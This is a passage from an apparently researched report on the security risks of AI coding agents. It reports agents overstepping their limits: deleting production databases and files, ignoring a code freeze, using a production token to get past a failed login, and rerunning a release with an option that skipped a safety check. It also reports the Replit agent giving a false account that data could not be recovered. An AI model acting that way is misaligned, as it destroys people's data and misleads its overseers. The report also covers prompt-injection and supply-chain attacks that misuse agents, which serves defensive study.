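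The doubled leak rate comes from comparing two groups of commits that differ in several ways, and differences in project and commit size could plausibly explain much of the gap. A bank therefore can't assume that its own leak rate will double when it gives Claude Code to engineers who maintain a twenty-year-old payment system. To isolate the agent's effect, researchers would have to compare the same developers on the same projects with and without the agent, and count leaks per line as well as per commit.

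Leaked credentials were also common long before coding agents. In July 2026, Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* tested credentials from a snapshot of 224 million public repositories and found 543,699 that still worked. Half had been public for more than 784 days, since before Claude Code existed. The oldest dated from 2009. GitHub blocks uploads that contain credentials it recognizes, but it doesn't recognize the form of 51.8 percent of the working ones.

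### MCP configuration files

An agent needs an address and usually a credential for each outside tool it connects to through MCP. These go into a configuration file, which developers often commit so that everyone on the team gets the same connections. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct credentials in public MCP configuration files. Nearly 20 percent were Google keys, and 14 percent were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which typically contain the address, user name and password.

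Many developers who put credentials in configuration files were probably following instructions. GitGuardian found that the documentation for MCP tools often recommends doing so, and developers copy the examples.

Hush Security, which also sells security products, examined about 82,000 of these files and classified every *credential slot*, a place in the file where a key or password belongs. A slot can hold the credential itself or a reference to a value stored elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* reports that 12 percent of slots held the credential itself. The share of files that leaked a credential may be different.

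Hush treats its counts as a lower bound because GitHub's search covers only the main version of each project, leaves out copies and limits the results of each query. Hush also checked earlier versions of 7,681 files that contained credentials. In 243 of them, someone had removed a credential from the current version but left it in the history.

Of the exposed credentials, 55 percent had no format that would identify the provider, including 31 percent that Hush classified as tokens for internal MCP servers. An internal server normally belongs to an organization, so these tokens suggest that some of the public files came from people's jobs. But outsiders may not be able to reach such servers from the internet. Hush didn't test any of the credentials, and it judged those without a known format by their names, length and randomness, so a few may not be credentials.

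The potential damage depends on what each credential gives access to and how long it works. Of the credentials whose scope Hush could determine, 53 percent gave access to a whole organization, account, workspace or database. Of those whose expiry rules it could determine, 80 percent didn't expire by default. A database password that a developer copied into the file for a brief test could therefore still give access to every table years later.

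### Screenshots from more than 300 companies

Agents have also published company data other than credentials. SC Media reports that researchers at Glow Security found over 13,000 screenshots from more than 300 companies in public GitHub repositories. The screenshots showed billing records, unreleased software and other internal work.

The agents published the pictures while trying to meet a code review requirement to show the software before and after a change. They needed to host the pictures where reviewers could see them, and they used public repositories. A tool called gitshot, which automates this kind of publishing, made the problem worse.

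This is a clear example of an overeager action. A developer who asks for a screenshot wants the reviewer to see it and hasn't agreed to make it public. Because the screenshots appear in the review as requested, the developer has no reason to ask where they are stored.

Many of the companies didn't know about the leak, often because the screenshots were in repositories under a personal GitHub account. A security team that monitors only the company's own account wouldn't see them, and a scanner that searches text for passwords wouldn't detect a customer's invoice in an image. Of these scans, Glow's gives the most direct evidence of coding agents exposing company data. But the number of screenshots doesn't indicate how many were sensitive, and some may have shown only a minor visual change, such as a new button color.

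### Internal repositories and the agent's own records

A credential can leak without becoming public. Who can read it depends on whether it ends up in a public repository, a company's internal repository, or the agent's own context and logs.

| Where the credential ends up | Who can read it | Can an outside scan find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public repository | Anyone | Often |
| Internal repository | Staff with access to the project, and their agents | No |
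| Agent's context and logs | The model provider, and anyone who can open the saved records | Only if someone publishes the records |

GitGuardian found that internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain a credential written directly into the code, according to TechRadar. Developers probably take less care when they believe only colleagues will see the code. Company projects also tend to be larger and connect to more systems, so they have more credentials to leak.

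A password leaked in an internal repository is more dangerous when agents inherit their developers' access, because every agent that runs for a developer with access to the repository can read the password. The online shop's agent found a password in a project file after a failed login.

The third destination is the agent's *context*, the text that the model receives at each step, including the contents of any file the agent has opened. If the model runs on the provider's servers, those contents go to another company. The security firm Knostic, in *AI coding assistants leaking secrets*, warns that if a credential is in the project folder, "there is a good chance the assistant has already ingested it". Knostic sells protection against this, but the warning is plausible because many projects keep their passwords in a file called `.env`, next to harmless settings that an agent may need.

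*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly exposed credentials. During a routine code review, the agent couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer. These are named values that programs use for settings and often for passwords. Across ten sessions, the agent read entire configuration files, exposing production passwords and access tokens for a human-resources system.

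An agent that needs one setting from a file could read only that line. Reading the whole file is easier and usually harmless, but it also copies every password in the file into the agent's context. A new session normally starts without the previous conversation, so a developer's objection in the first session may have no effect in the second unless somebody writes it into the agent's instructions. According to the report, the agent admitted the leak, but a model can produce a convincing confession to something that never happened, so the commands in the session logs would be better evidence. This is also a single case, so it can't show how common such leaks are.

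Once a credential is in an agent's context, it can be copied into other files. Agent programs often save session transcripts, and some agents write memory files or notes for the next session. Apiiro found credentials in all of these on GitHub, along with passwords in deployment notes and in the automatic-approval settings of Microsoft's Copilot. Thieves can also use malware to take such files from a developer's computer. A company that searches only its source code will miss these copies, and the developer may not know they exist.

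### What public scans miss about company code

Most companies keep their code in private repositories, which the public scans can't read. Apiiro's count of 63 organizations therefore includes only those whose files became public. It doesn't measure how many companies have the same kind of passwords in internal projects or on developers' laptops.

Apiiro's rate of 1.1 percent might be too low for a company. Professional developers work with production databases more often than hobbyists do, so their approved commands may contain more passwords. It could also be too high, because people who publish their settings files may be less careful than average, and many companies give developers a secrets manager that keeps passwords out of commands.

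If the rate did apply, a company with 50,000 developers who each had one settings file would have about 550 files containing credentials. Most would never become public, but any program running on those machines under the developer's account, including the agent, could still read them.

All the firms behind these scans sell security products, and some sell a remedy for the problem they measured. GitGuardian, for example, offers a product that checks developers' computers for credentials in files saved by coding agents. The firms therefore have a reason to headline large numbers, such as 31,088 credentials instead of the 5,343 that worked. Their commercial interest is less of a reason to doubt the counts, because rivals can search the same public files, and Apiiro and GitGuardian independently found the same kind of leak. None of the scans shows how often an outsider used an exposed credential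 to get into a company's systems.

Keeping all official code private doesn't prevent public leaks either. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that the cloud security firm Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies in 2025 and found that 65 percent had leaked verified credentials on GitHub. Many of the credentials were in deleted copies of projects or in developers' own repositories. One company that leaked data had 14 listed team members and no public repositories.

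## Incidents in which agents changed production systems and databases

Agents have also destroyed live systems and data using access they already had, without a leak or an attacker. Most people who have described such cases are individual developers or run small companies. The main exception is a case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), where the company and its employees disagree about the cause.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

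AWS launched the coding agent Kiro in July 2025. Amazon sells it to customers, and its own engineers also use it. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026) reports that in mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro change a system that shows AWS customers what they are spending. The agent concluded that the best option was to "delete and recreate the environment" (the servers and settings the system runs on), and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

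Four people familiar with the outage described it to the newspaper. Employees also said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions, an arrangement known as inherited access. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved hadn't required it. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

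In a reply published on 20 February, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a *role* (a named set of permissions) that was broader than expected.

| Point | Employees, in the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro act without a second approval | A misconfigured role |
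| Deletion of the environment | Kiro chose it | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Extent | One system used by customers | One service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions; no customer inquiries |
| Another outage involving an AI tool | Yes, a few months earlier | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

The last row is hard to interpret. Three employees said that the earlier outage involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon first told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the other incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon therefore acknowledged two incidents, and its later denial probably concerns where the other one happened, not whether it happened.

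Both sides describe the event as small. The Financial Times noted that neither disruption was nearly as severe as the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which took many companies' websites and apps offline.

### Whether any tool could have caused it

Amazon mainly argues that the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true of the permissions, since an ordinary script using the same role could also have deleted the environment. A narrower role would have prevented Kiro from deleting it, however bad its plan was.

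But a role only makes a deletion possible, and someone or something still has to choose it. When a script deletes something, a person has made that choice. If the employees' account is right, the engineers asked the agent to fix a problem, and the agent chose deletion as the fix. An engineer might have had the same idea, since rebuilding a broken environment from scratch is normal on test systems, but most would probably have hesitated before doing it on a system that customers were using.

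Amazon's explanation also doesn't account for the permission prompt. The spokesperson said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action. A broad role affects whether AWS accepts a deletion, but not whether Kiro asks the engineer before sending it. So either somebody had changed the default or the engineer approved the deletion at the prompt, perhaps without realizing what it would do. Amazon didn't specify which. Managed settings might have prevented the outage if somebody had changed the default.

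Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon is one of the few companies that could test this by comparing outages per production change with and without agents, but it hasn't published such a comparison. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon also never published its internal report on the outage. Outsiders therefore have to weigh the accounts of anonymous employees, some of them sceptical of the company's push for weekly AI use, against that of Amazon, which sells the agent in question.

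Amazon added several safeguards after the outage, including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review brings in another person who can object, which correcting the role alone would not have done. This suggests that Amazon also saw the lack of such a check as part of the problem, although companies often add several safeguards at once after an outage. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, and that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". On this view, Amazon is right that its access controls were at fault, but that does little to defend how it deployed the agent.

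### The dispute over approval rules at Amazon

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site failed several times, once for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of the factors. According to the newspaper, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

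Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report that somebody deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. The newspaper saw both versions. Roytburg also cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. That could mean more review for everyone, with no special rule for AI, so the accounts may conflict less than they seem to.

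In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer, rather than the tool, made the change and could have questioned the advice first. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked Amazon's insistence that no AI-written code was involved. A company that reviews only the code an agent writes would have missed this error.

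Amazon's later guidance is about how it judges engineers. On 27 October, Terkowitz (2026) made a memo public in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In it, engineering leaders call measures such as token usage and tool adoption "deeply flawed" and prefer long-term outcomes. They also tell engineers who haven't adopted AI to do so as soon as possible. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, describes the change as emphasizing results for customers over how much AI engineers use. This could reduce one source of pressure, because an engineer whose manager counts AI use has a reason to let the agent finish the job. But the guidance doesn't show whether the sign-off rule existed. The peer review that AWS introduced after the Kiro outage appears to be the only such rule Amazon has confirmed.

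### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a service that provides a coding agent and hosts the finished program. The University of Alicante blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes the task as building a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a database of business contacts. Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days and had told it to freeze the code, but when he came back the database was empty.

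The app's database was also on Replit, and the agent had access to the live data while doing development work, so it didn't need to find a password. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and said that this "should never be possible".

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that, before the deletion, Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. But this freeze was only text in a chat, and nothing outside the model enforced it. In later tests by Lim and Neo, even an explicit written rule didn't stop every model.

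The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin soon posted that "the rollback did work". The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Accounts differ on whether Lemkin or Replit recovered the data, with Fortune (2025) reporting that Lemkin did so manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

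Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. According to Fortune, Replit also improved its rollback system and began developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is the strongest of these measures because it would work even if an agent ignored an instruction again.

### PocketOS and the Railway token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an AI agent deleted the company's production database in April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April and says it took nine seconds.

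Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an agent at PocketOS that was working in a *staging* environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, on a task that did not involve live data. When it ran into a problem with credentials, it tried to solve the problem itself, using a token for Railway, the cloud service that hosted the company's systems. PocketOS had intended the token for one limited function, but Railway accepted it for much more. The agent sent one request to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production database.

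As in the invented example of the online shop, a login problem in a test system led the agent to a credential for production. But The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS hadn't realized the token allowed this kind of access. A colleague who reviewed the company's stored credentials might therefore have passed over it as harmless.

Railway's interface deleted the volume immediately instead of asking for confirmation. The agent had also received written safety rules, but they did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it produced a "confession" listing the rules it had broken. Like the confession Udinmwen reported, this is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The Verge similarly advises skepticism about details that come from the chatbot.

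The deletion also erased the recent backups, which were on the same volume. Techzine reports that the newest remaining backup was months old, and that staff had to reconstruct bookings by hand. Rental companies couldn't find the records of some customers who had arrived to collect their cars. Techzine says that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the last few months of data, while The Verge says the data "was eventually recovered". The most likely explanation is that Techzine described an earlier stage.

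### Deletions that looked like routine commands

In late July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website that compared software tools, in order to rework its comparison pages. The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems with the database schema. Within ten minutes it had emptied all 22 tables, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab based on the developer's Reddit post.

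The command was `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's schema, works out what the schema should look like by replaying all the project's saved migrations in a scratch copy called a *shadow database*. According to a Prisma blog post, the tool wipes this copy at the start of every run "with no prompt", because a scratch copy contains nothing worth keeping. Prisma usually creates the copy itself, but hosted databases often don't allow that, so the developer has to supply the address of a database to use.

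In this case, the agent supplied the address of the production database. Prisma wiped it and rebuilt the tables from outdated migrations. Two tables disappeared because the migrations didn't include them. The site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools, and the developer could restore only part of the data from backups and other sources.

A permission prompt might not have prevented this. A "diff" command usually compares things without changing them, and the dangerous part was an address later in the command. To refuse it, the developer would have had to recognize that address and know what Prisma does to a shadow database. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, quotes the developer as saying they had "vibe coded" the project, meaning that AI had written most of it. Someone who works that way is unlikely to know about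 shadow databases. A read-only login would have blocked the deletion even if nobody understood the command.

Command-line tools can show an agent how to bypass a warning. According to the same Prisma post, when a warning stops an unattended run, the error message includes the option that ignores it, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to get the command to succeed may add that option. Prisma describes a case in which a request to change one field led to the deletion of 87 tables because the project's settings file pointed at production. Prisma has since removed an older prompt that would reset the whole database if answered with a single "y".

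A similar mistake in September destroyed files instead of a database. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked Claude Code to repair software that analyzes stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. While clearing out the folder, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The clean-up also destroyed the project's stored history, and the developer had no copy elsewhere.

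The developer had authorized the clean-up, and the agent was wrong only about what it would delete, so the case was an honest mistake rather than an overeager action. The same is probably true of the Prisma case, whereas the PocketOS agent looked for a way around a failed login. More explicit instructions might have helped at PocketOS, but the options developer had already given the right instruction.

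### Anthropic's internal incidents and near misses

Anthropic has, unusually, described several incidents among its own staff. They include attempted migrations on a production database and an agent uploading an engineer's token to an internal cluster. Anthropic doesn't report what stopped the migrations or whether anyone misused the token. The token never left the company, but other users of the shared cluster might have been able to read it.

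Anthropic gives more detail about some other cases, adapted from the log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", probably meaning copies on their own machine, but the agent deleted the branches in the shared code store that matched a pattern. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the cluster job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In another case, a release command failed a safety check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check.

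In August 2026 Anthropic described three actions that its automated permission check had stopped:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, an agent attempted the mass shutdown described earlier, which would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.
- A user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control.

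When the agent at Anthropic attempted to change billing access, it tried to grant a role with too many permissions. Amazon blamed its outage on such a role and treated this as a human error made before the agent started work. If nobody had stopped the agent at Anthropic, a later outage could have looked like a simple case of misconfigured access.

In each of the three cases, the agent then found a safer method or asked the user. The cases are useful because the check intervened before any damage was done, and public incident reports rarely include such examples. But Anthropic chose them for a post promoting the check, and it doesn't report how many similar actions the check missed in the same period. The log is better evidence of what goes wrong because it records failures that reflect badly on Anthropic. It also shows that agents make these mistakes even at a company whose engineers know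 the model very well.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Access the agent had | Missing pushback | Reversibility | Size of organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | An engineer's role, broader than expected | Approval by a second person | Interruption ended after 13 hours | Very large |
| Replit, July 2025 | The live database on the same platform | Anything to enforce the written freeze | Rollback restored the data | Small |
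| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token with more power than intended | Confirmation by the cloud service | Data eventually recovered, by one account | Small |
| Prisma, July 2026 | Direct access to the live database | Confirmation before the wipe | Partial | One developer |
| Options data, September 2026 | The developer's own files | A check on where the links led | No remote copy | One developer |
| Anthropic, attempted migrations | A production database | Not reported | No loss reported | Large |
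| Anthropic, three stopped actions | A code-sharing site, a cluster and cloud roles | None; the automated check objected | Stopped before any damage | Large |

In the first five cases, the systems accepted the agent's commands as valid, so a security team looking for failed logins or unknown users would have found nothing. But the table can't show that this is typical of agent mistakes, because when a database rejects a bad command, the developer sees only an error message and has little reason to publish an account of it.

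How much each victim lost depended largely on backup decisions made before the agent started, so a company can't judge how badly an agent behaved from the size of the loss. Replit kept older versions of the database, so Lemkin got his data back even though the agent had ignored his instructions. PocketOS kept its recent backups on the volume that the agent deleted. The developer with the stock-options data had given careful instructions but had no copy to restore.

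Unlike the other incidents, the AWS one caused an interruption but no reported loss of customer data. This may reflect better engineering, or just that Cost Explorer displays information AWS also stores elsewhere. An agent with the same role on a system that held the only copy of some data could have done more damage.

### Why reported cases give no rate

The rate of these incidents can't be calculated because neither the number of incidents nor the number of times an agent could have caused one is available. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, collected 188 cases in which coding agents and other AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The risk per session would be roughly one in 5,000 if those cases came from a million sessions with access to production, and about one in five million if they came from a billion.

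The true number of incidents could be higher or lower than the number reported. A case becomes public only if someone notices the damage, links it to an agent and decides to publish it. Harmless cases, such as the deleted scratch tables that Salomon and colleagues describe, will mostly stay private. But several public cases each rest on one person's social media post, and the developer in the options case has since deleted theirs. Repeated coverage also makes a few cases look like many. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page groups three reports of the July deletion under one incident.

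Some public cases may not involve coding agents. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. The story is about unsupervised access, but it may have little relevance to software developers.

Small firms are probably overrepresented among the publicly known incidents. A founder like Crane can publish an account the next day without asking anyone, while an engineer at a large company usually has a duty of confidentiality, and the company has lawyers and a press office. The Kiro outage became public two months later, and only because employees spoke anonymously to a newspaper. A small firm's customers may also notice a failure at once, as the car rental companies did, while a large firm can often restore an internal system before anyone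 outside notices.

The effect could be large enough to make small firms appear to have more incidents than large firms when they have fewer. For example, if small firms had 40 incidents in a year and published one in four, while large firms had 200 and published one in 100, the public would see ten cases from small firms and two from large ones. These numbers are invented, but the public cases don't rule them out.

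Small firms may also have more incidents per developer, because they are less likely to have a separate test database, backups in another place or a colleague whose job is to approve changes. If so, their overrepresentation partly reflects a real difference in risk, and their experience would not apply directly to a large company with better controls.

Press interest may make incidents at large technology firms easier to find than those at large firms in other industries, which employ many developers and hold a great deal of sensitive data. Amazon described its outage as a limited event that prompted no customer inquiries, but it still made international news because Amazon sells the agent involved. A similar interruption at an insurance company would probably have gone unreported, even if an employee had described it publicly.

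## Attacks through agents and their extensions

An attacker who takes over a coding agent, or an add-on that runs beside it, gets the same inherited access that has let agents delete databases by mistake. Attackers targeted developers' machines for the credentials on them long before agents existed. An attacker may now also find an agent there that can search the machine, run commands and act on text from strangers. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares the misuse of installed agents to "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted tools already on the computer.

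Jha and colleagues count agents as part of the *software supply chain*, the outside code and tools that go into a company's software. Agents rely on extensions, packages and MCP servers that other people publish, and many of these update automatically. Suppose the editors of 50,000 developers each check for updates once a day, at random times. A tampered update that stays available for 11 hours would reach about 23,000 machines, while one removed after 11 minutes would reach about 380. Attacks in October 2026 lasted roughly these two lengths of time.

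### The Amazon Q extension

The attack on Amazon's Q coding assistant in July 2025 could have done great damage. The affected extension for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), had nearly a million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. The attacker got in with a GitHub token whose permissions were too broad, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The token let the attacker add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

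The code ran when the extension started, but the attacker's syntax error, rather than a safeguard, kept it from calling the agent, so AWS reported no damage to customers. The public catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), also describes the code as inert, though the entry probably draws on AWS's analysis.

### The Nx packages

Nx is a tool that JavaScript developers use to build and test large projects. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours. According to the Nx team's account in Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated pipeline and stole its token for publishing to npm. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, Nx's own extension for VS Code installed the malicious versions automatically, so some developers received them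 without choosing to install anything.

The malware in the compromised Nx npm packages collected environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens. It also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the machine and used any agent it found to search for more files worth stealing. It then uploaded the results to public repositories under the victim's GitHub account. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, call the incident one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to misuse AI developer tools.

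Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* gives the most detailed count of the harm. The attack exposed credentials from more than 1,700 users, and researchers verified over 2,000 distinct credentials. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. The repositories belonged to at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of them organizations, and one organization had over 700 repositories exposed. Unlike most of the scans of public settings files, these findings are direct evidence of harm to companies.

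The number of downloads is a poor guide to the number of victims. Nx had about six million installs a week, or about 143,000 in an average four-hour period. Many of those installs probably fetched an older version, because projects often fix the exact version of each package they use. The malware uploaded data only from machines that had GitHub's command-line tool, so an unknown number of people may have run it without having any data published.

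Wiz contacted more than 50 major organizations about the attack, and the vast majority hadn't known about it, often because the evidence was in employees' own repositories rather than in company logs. More than a day after GitHub removed the public repositories, almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. That share fell to about 5 percent only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

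The agents contributed little to the theft. About half of the victims had an agent installed, and some of those agents weren't set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, a rare case of a model's refusals hindering a real attack. Gemini's default limits on which folders it could search stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive.

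The agents' searches led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 or so files contained fewer than 100 distinct working credentials, less than 5 percent of the total that researchers verified. The malware took GitHub tokens directly, so the exposure of private repositories didn't depend on the agents. Wiz sells cloud security and would have had a more newsworthy result if the agents had done more, which makes its finding more credible.

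### Package attacks in 2026

In 2026 attackers also targeted the files and add-ons that agents load. *Config Files That Run Code*, a report by SafeDep, which sells protection against malicious packages, describes a worm called Miasma that planted the same malicious code in seven kinds of configuration file. Some were for Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, and others were for ordinary package managers. Such files can run commands as soon as a developer opens a project or installs its packages, even if the developer never prompts the agent.

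On 9 September someone used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious version of an MCP server called `dforge-mcp`. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that it remained the newest version for about 36 minutes. The code would have given the attacker remote control of a machine, but it ran only when somebody started the server. A company that tested new packages only by installing them could have missed it. The security firm CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organization.

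The same month, an attacker tampered with a plugin that gives the AI agent OpenClaw a memory of earlier conversations. OpenClaw isn't limited to coding, but SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes malware that looked for developers' credentials, including those for GitHub, npm and Amazon's cloud. Malware in an unrelated package might have found the same stored credentials, but the plugin also gave the attacker users' prompts, including any passwords they typed.

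Tensorlake is a service for running agents and the code they write in isolation. Researchers found a malicious release of its software development kit on 8 October, about 11 minutes after it was published, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The malware ran during installation, on the developer's own machine or a company server, where Tensorlake's isolation did not protect against it. It could run without an agent, but it reportedly stole configuration files for several AI tools, along with npm and GitHub tokens.

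The law firm Mishcon de Reya links the Tensorlake attack to Shai-Hulud, a worm that uses stolen publishing tokens to spread into more packages. In some circumstances, revoking a stolen GitHub token could trigger code that wipes the victim's files. Replacing leaked credentials quickly is normally the right response, but a company may need to disconnect the infected machine first.

One attempted attack depended on an agent. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes how the security firm Forever Security found a file of instructions for Codex in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The instructions were to change Codex's settings, connect to an MCP server that the attacker had chosen and install a malicious package. Forever's product blocked the package before installation, and npm later removed it. The researchers didn't know how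 the file had reached the computer.

In Forever's own isolated tests, Codex usually followed the instructions in the file. The case shows that somebody has tried this method, but it is weak evidence of how common the method is, because it involves one customer and the firm sells the product that stopped the attack.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace that the Cursor editor uses for extensions. It stayed there for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's statement in CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so some of those users probably received the copy without doing anything. Checking the publisher's name wouldn't have revealed the tampering, because the copy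 appeared under Anthropic's official marketplace account.

An Anthropic employee said nobody had broken into the company's systems. Microsoft found no sign of the malicious version in its own marketplace or on npm, as Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes malicious code that started as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The code sent the attacker details of the machine and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The names alone would show the attacker which machines held cloud keys.

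The code also installed a key that would let the attacker log in remotely. On most Windows and Mac machines the key didn't give the attacker access, because the login service was off and turning it on required administrator rights. A Mac with the service already on was open to the attacker. Uninstalling the extension could leave the key and other files behind, so Cursor advised affected developers to isolate the machine, clean it and replace every credential on it.

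The malicious code didn't use the Claude Code agent, and a tampered color theme could have carried it just as well. However, the attack began with records of agents' work. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), citing BleepingComputer, traces it to a key held by Fireworks AI, which Cursor used to train and run models. The key gave access to past coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, some of which still contained credentials. The attackers used those credentials to get into other Cursor systems.

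Cursor says that fewer than 0.05 percent of its users had sessions exposed and that fewer than 0.01 percent of customers had credentials compromised. Even so, the incident is a documented case of attackers using credentials from stored agent sessions, whereas the scans of public code showed only a risk of this.

### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

Researchers have demonstrated many more ways to break into coding tools than attackers are known to have used. Three of the five incidents in Ganesan's table also appear to be demonstrations. In one, an agent read a malicious GitHub issue and copied the contents of private repositories into a public pull request. The table lists no victims for any of the three, so they can't be counted as confirmed harm alongside Nx.

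In autumn 2026, Forever Security disclosed flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools. These browsers let an agent preview the web page it is working on, but in each tool a page or local file could do something that an ordinary browser should prevent. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes the results and the vendors' responses.

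| Tool | What the researchers achieved | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Ran a program on the developer's machine | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Displayed a false web address | Fixed on 13 October |
| Codex | Read other files on the disk, including credentials | No fix |
| VS Code | Read other files on the disk, including credentials | No fix |
| Claude Desktop | Read other files on the disk, including credentials | Apparently fixed |

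Help Net Security lists only Codex and VS Code as still unfixed, which implies that Anthropic fixed Claude Desktop. Anthropic had declined Forever's report but accepted one that another firm filed the next day. Microsoft also declined Forever's report, because the developer must first choose to trust the project, and OpenAI hadn't replied. The file-reading attack needed a click, and the Cursor attack needed the developer's approval and didn't work every time.

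GhostApproval, a flaw that Wiz found in six coding tools, could let a malicious project get an agent to change files outside the project and give an attacker control of the machine. Developers couldn't rely on approval prompts to stop this. In Claude Code and some other tools, the prompt didn't make clear which file the agent would really change, and Windsurf made the change before asking. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Anthropic rejected Wiz's report, but Claude Code now identifies the real file. Wiz knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

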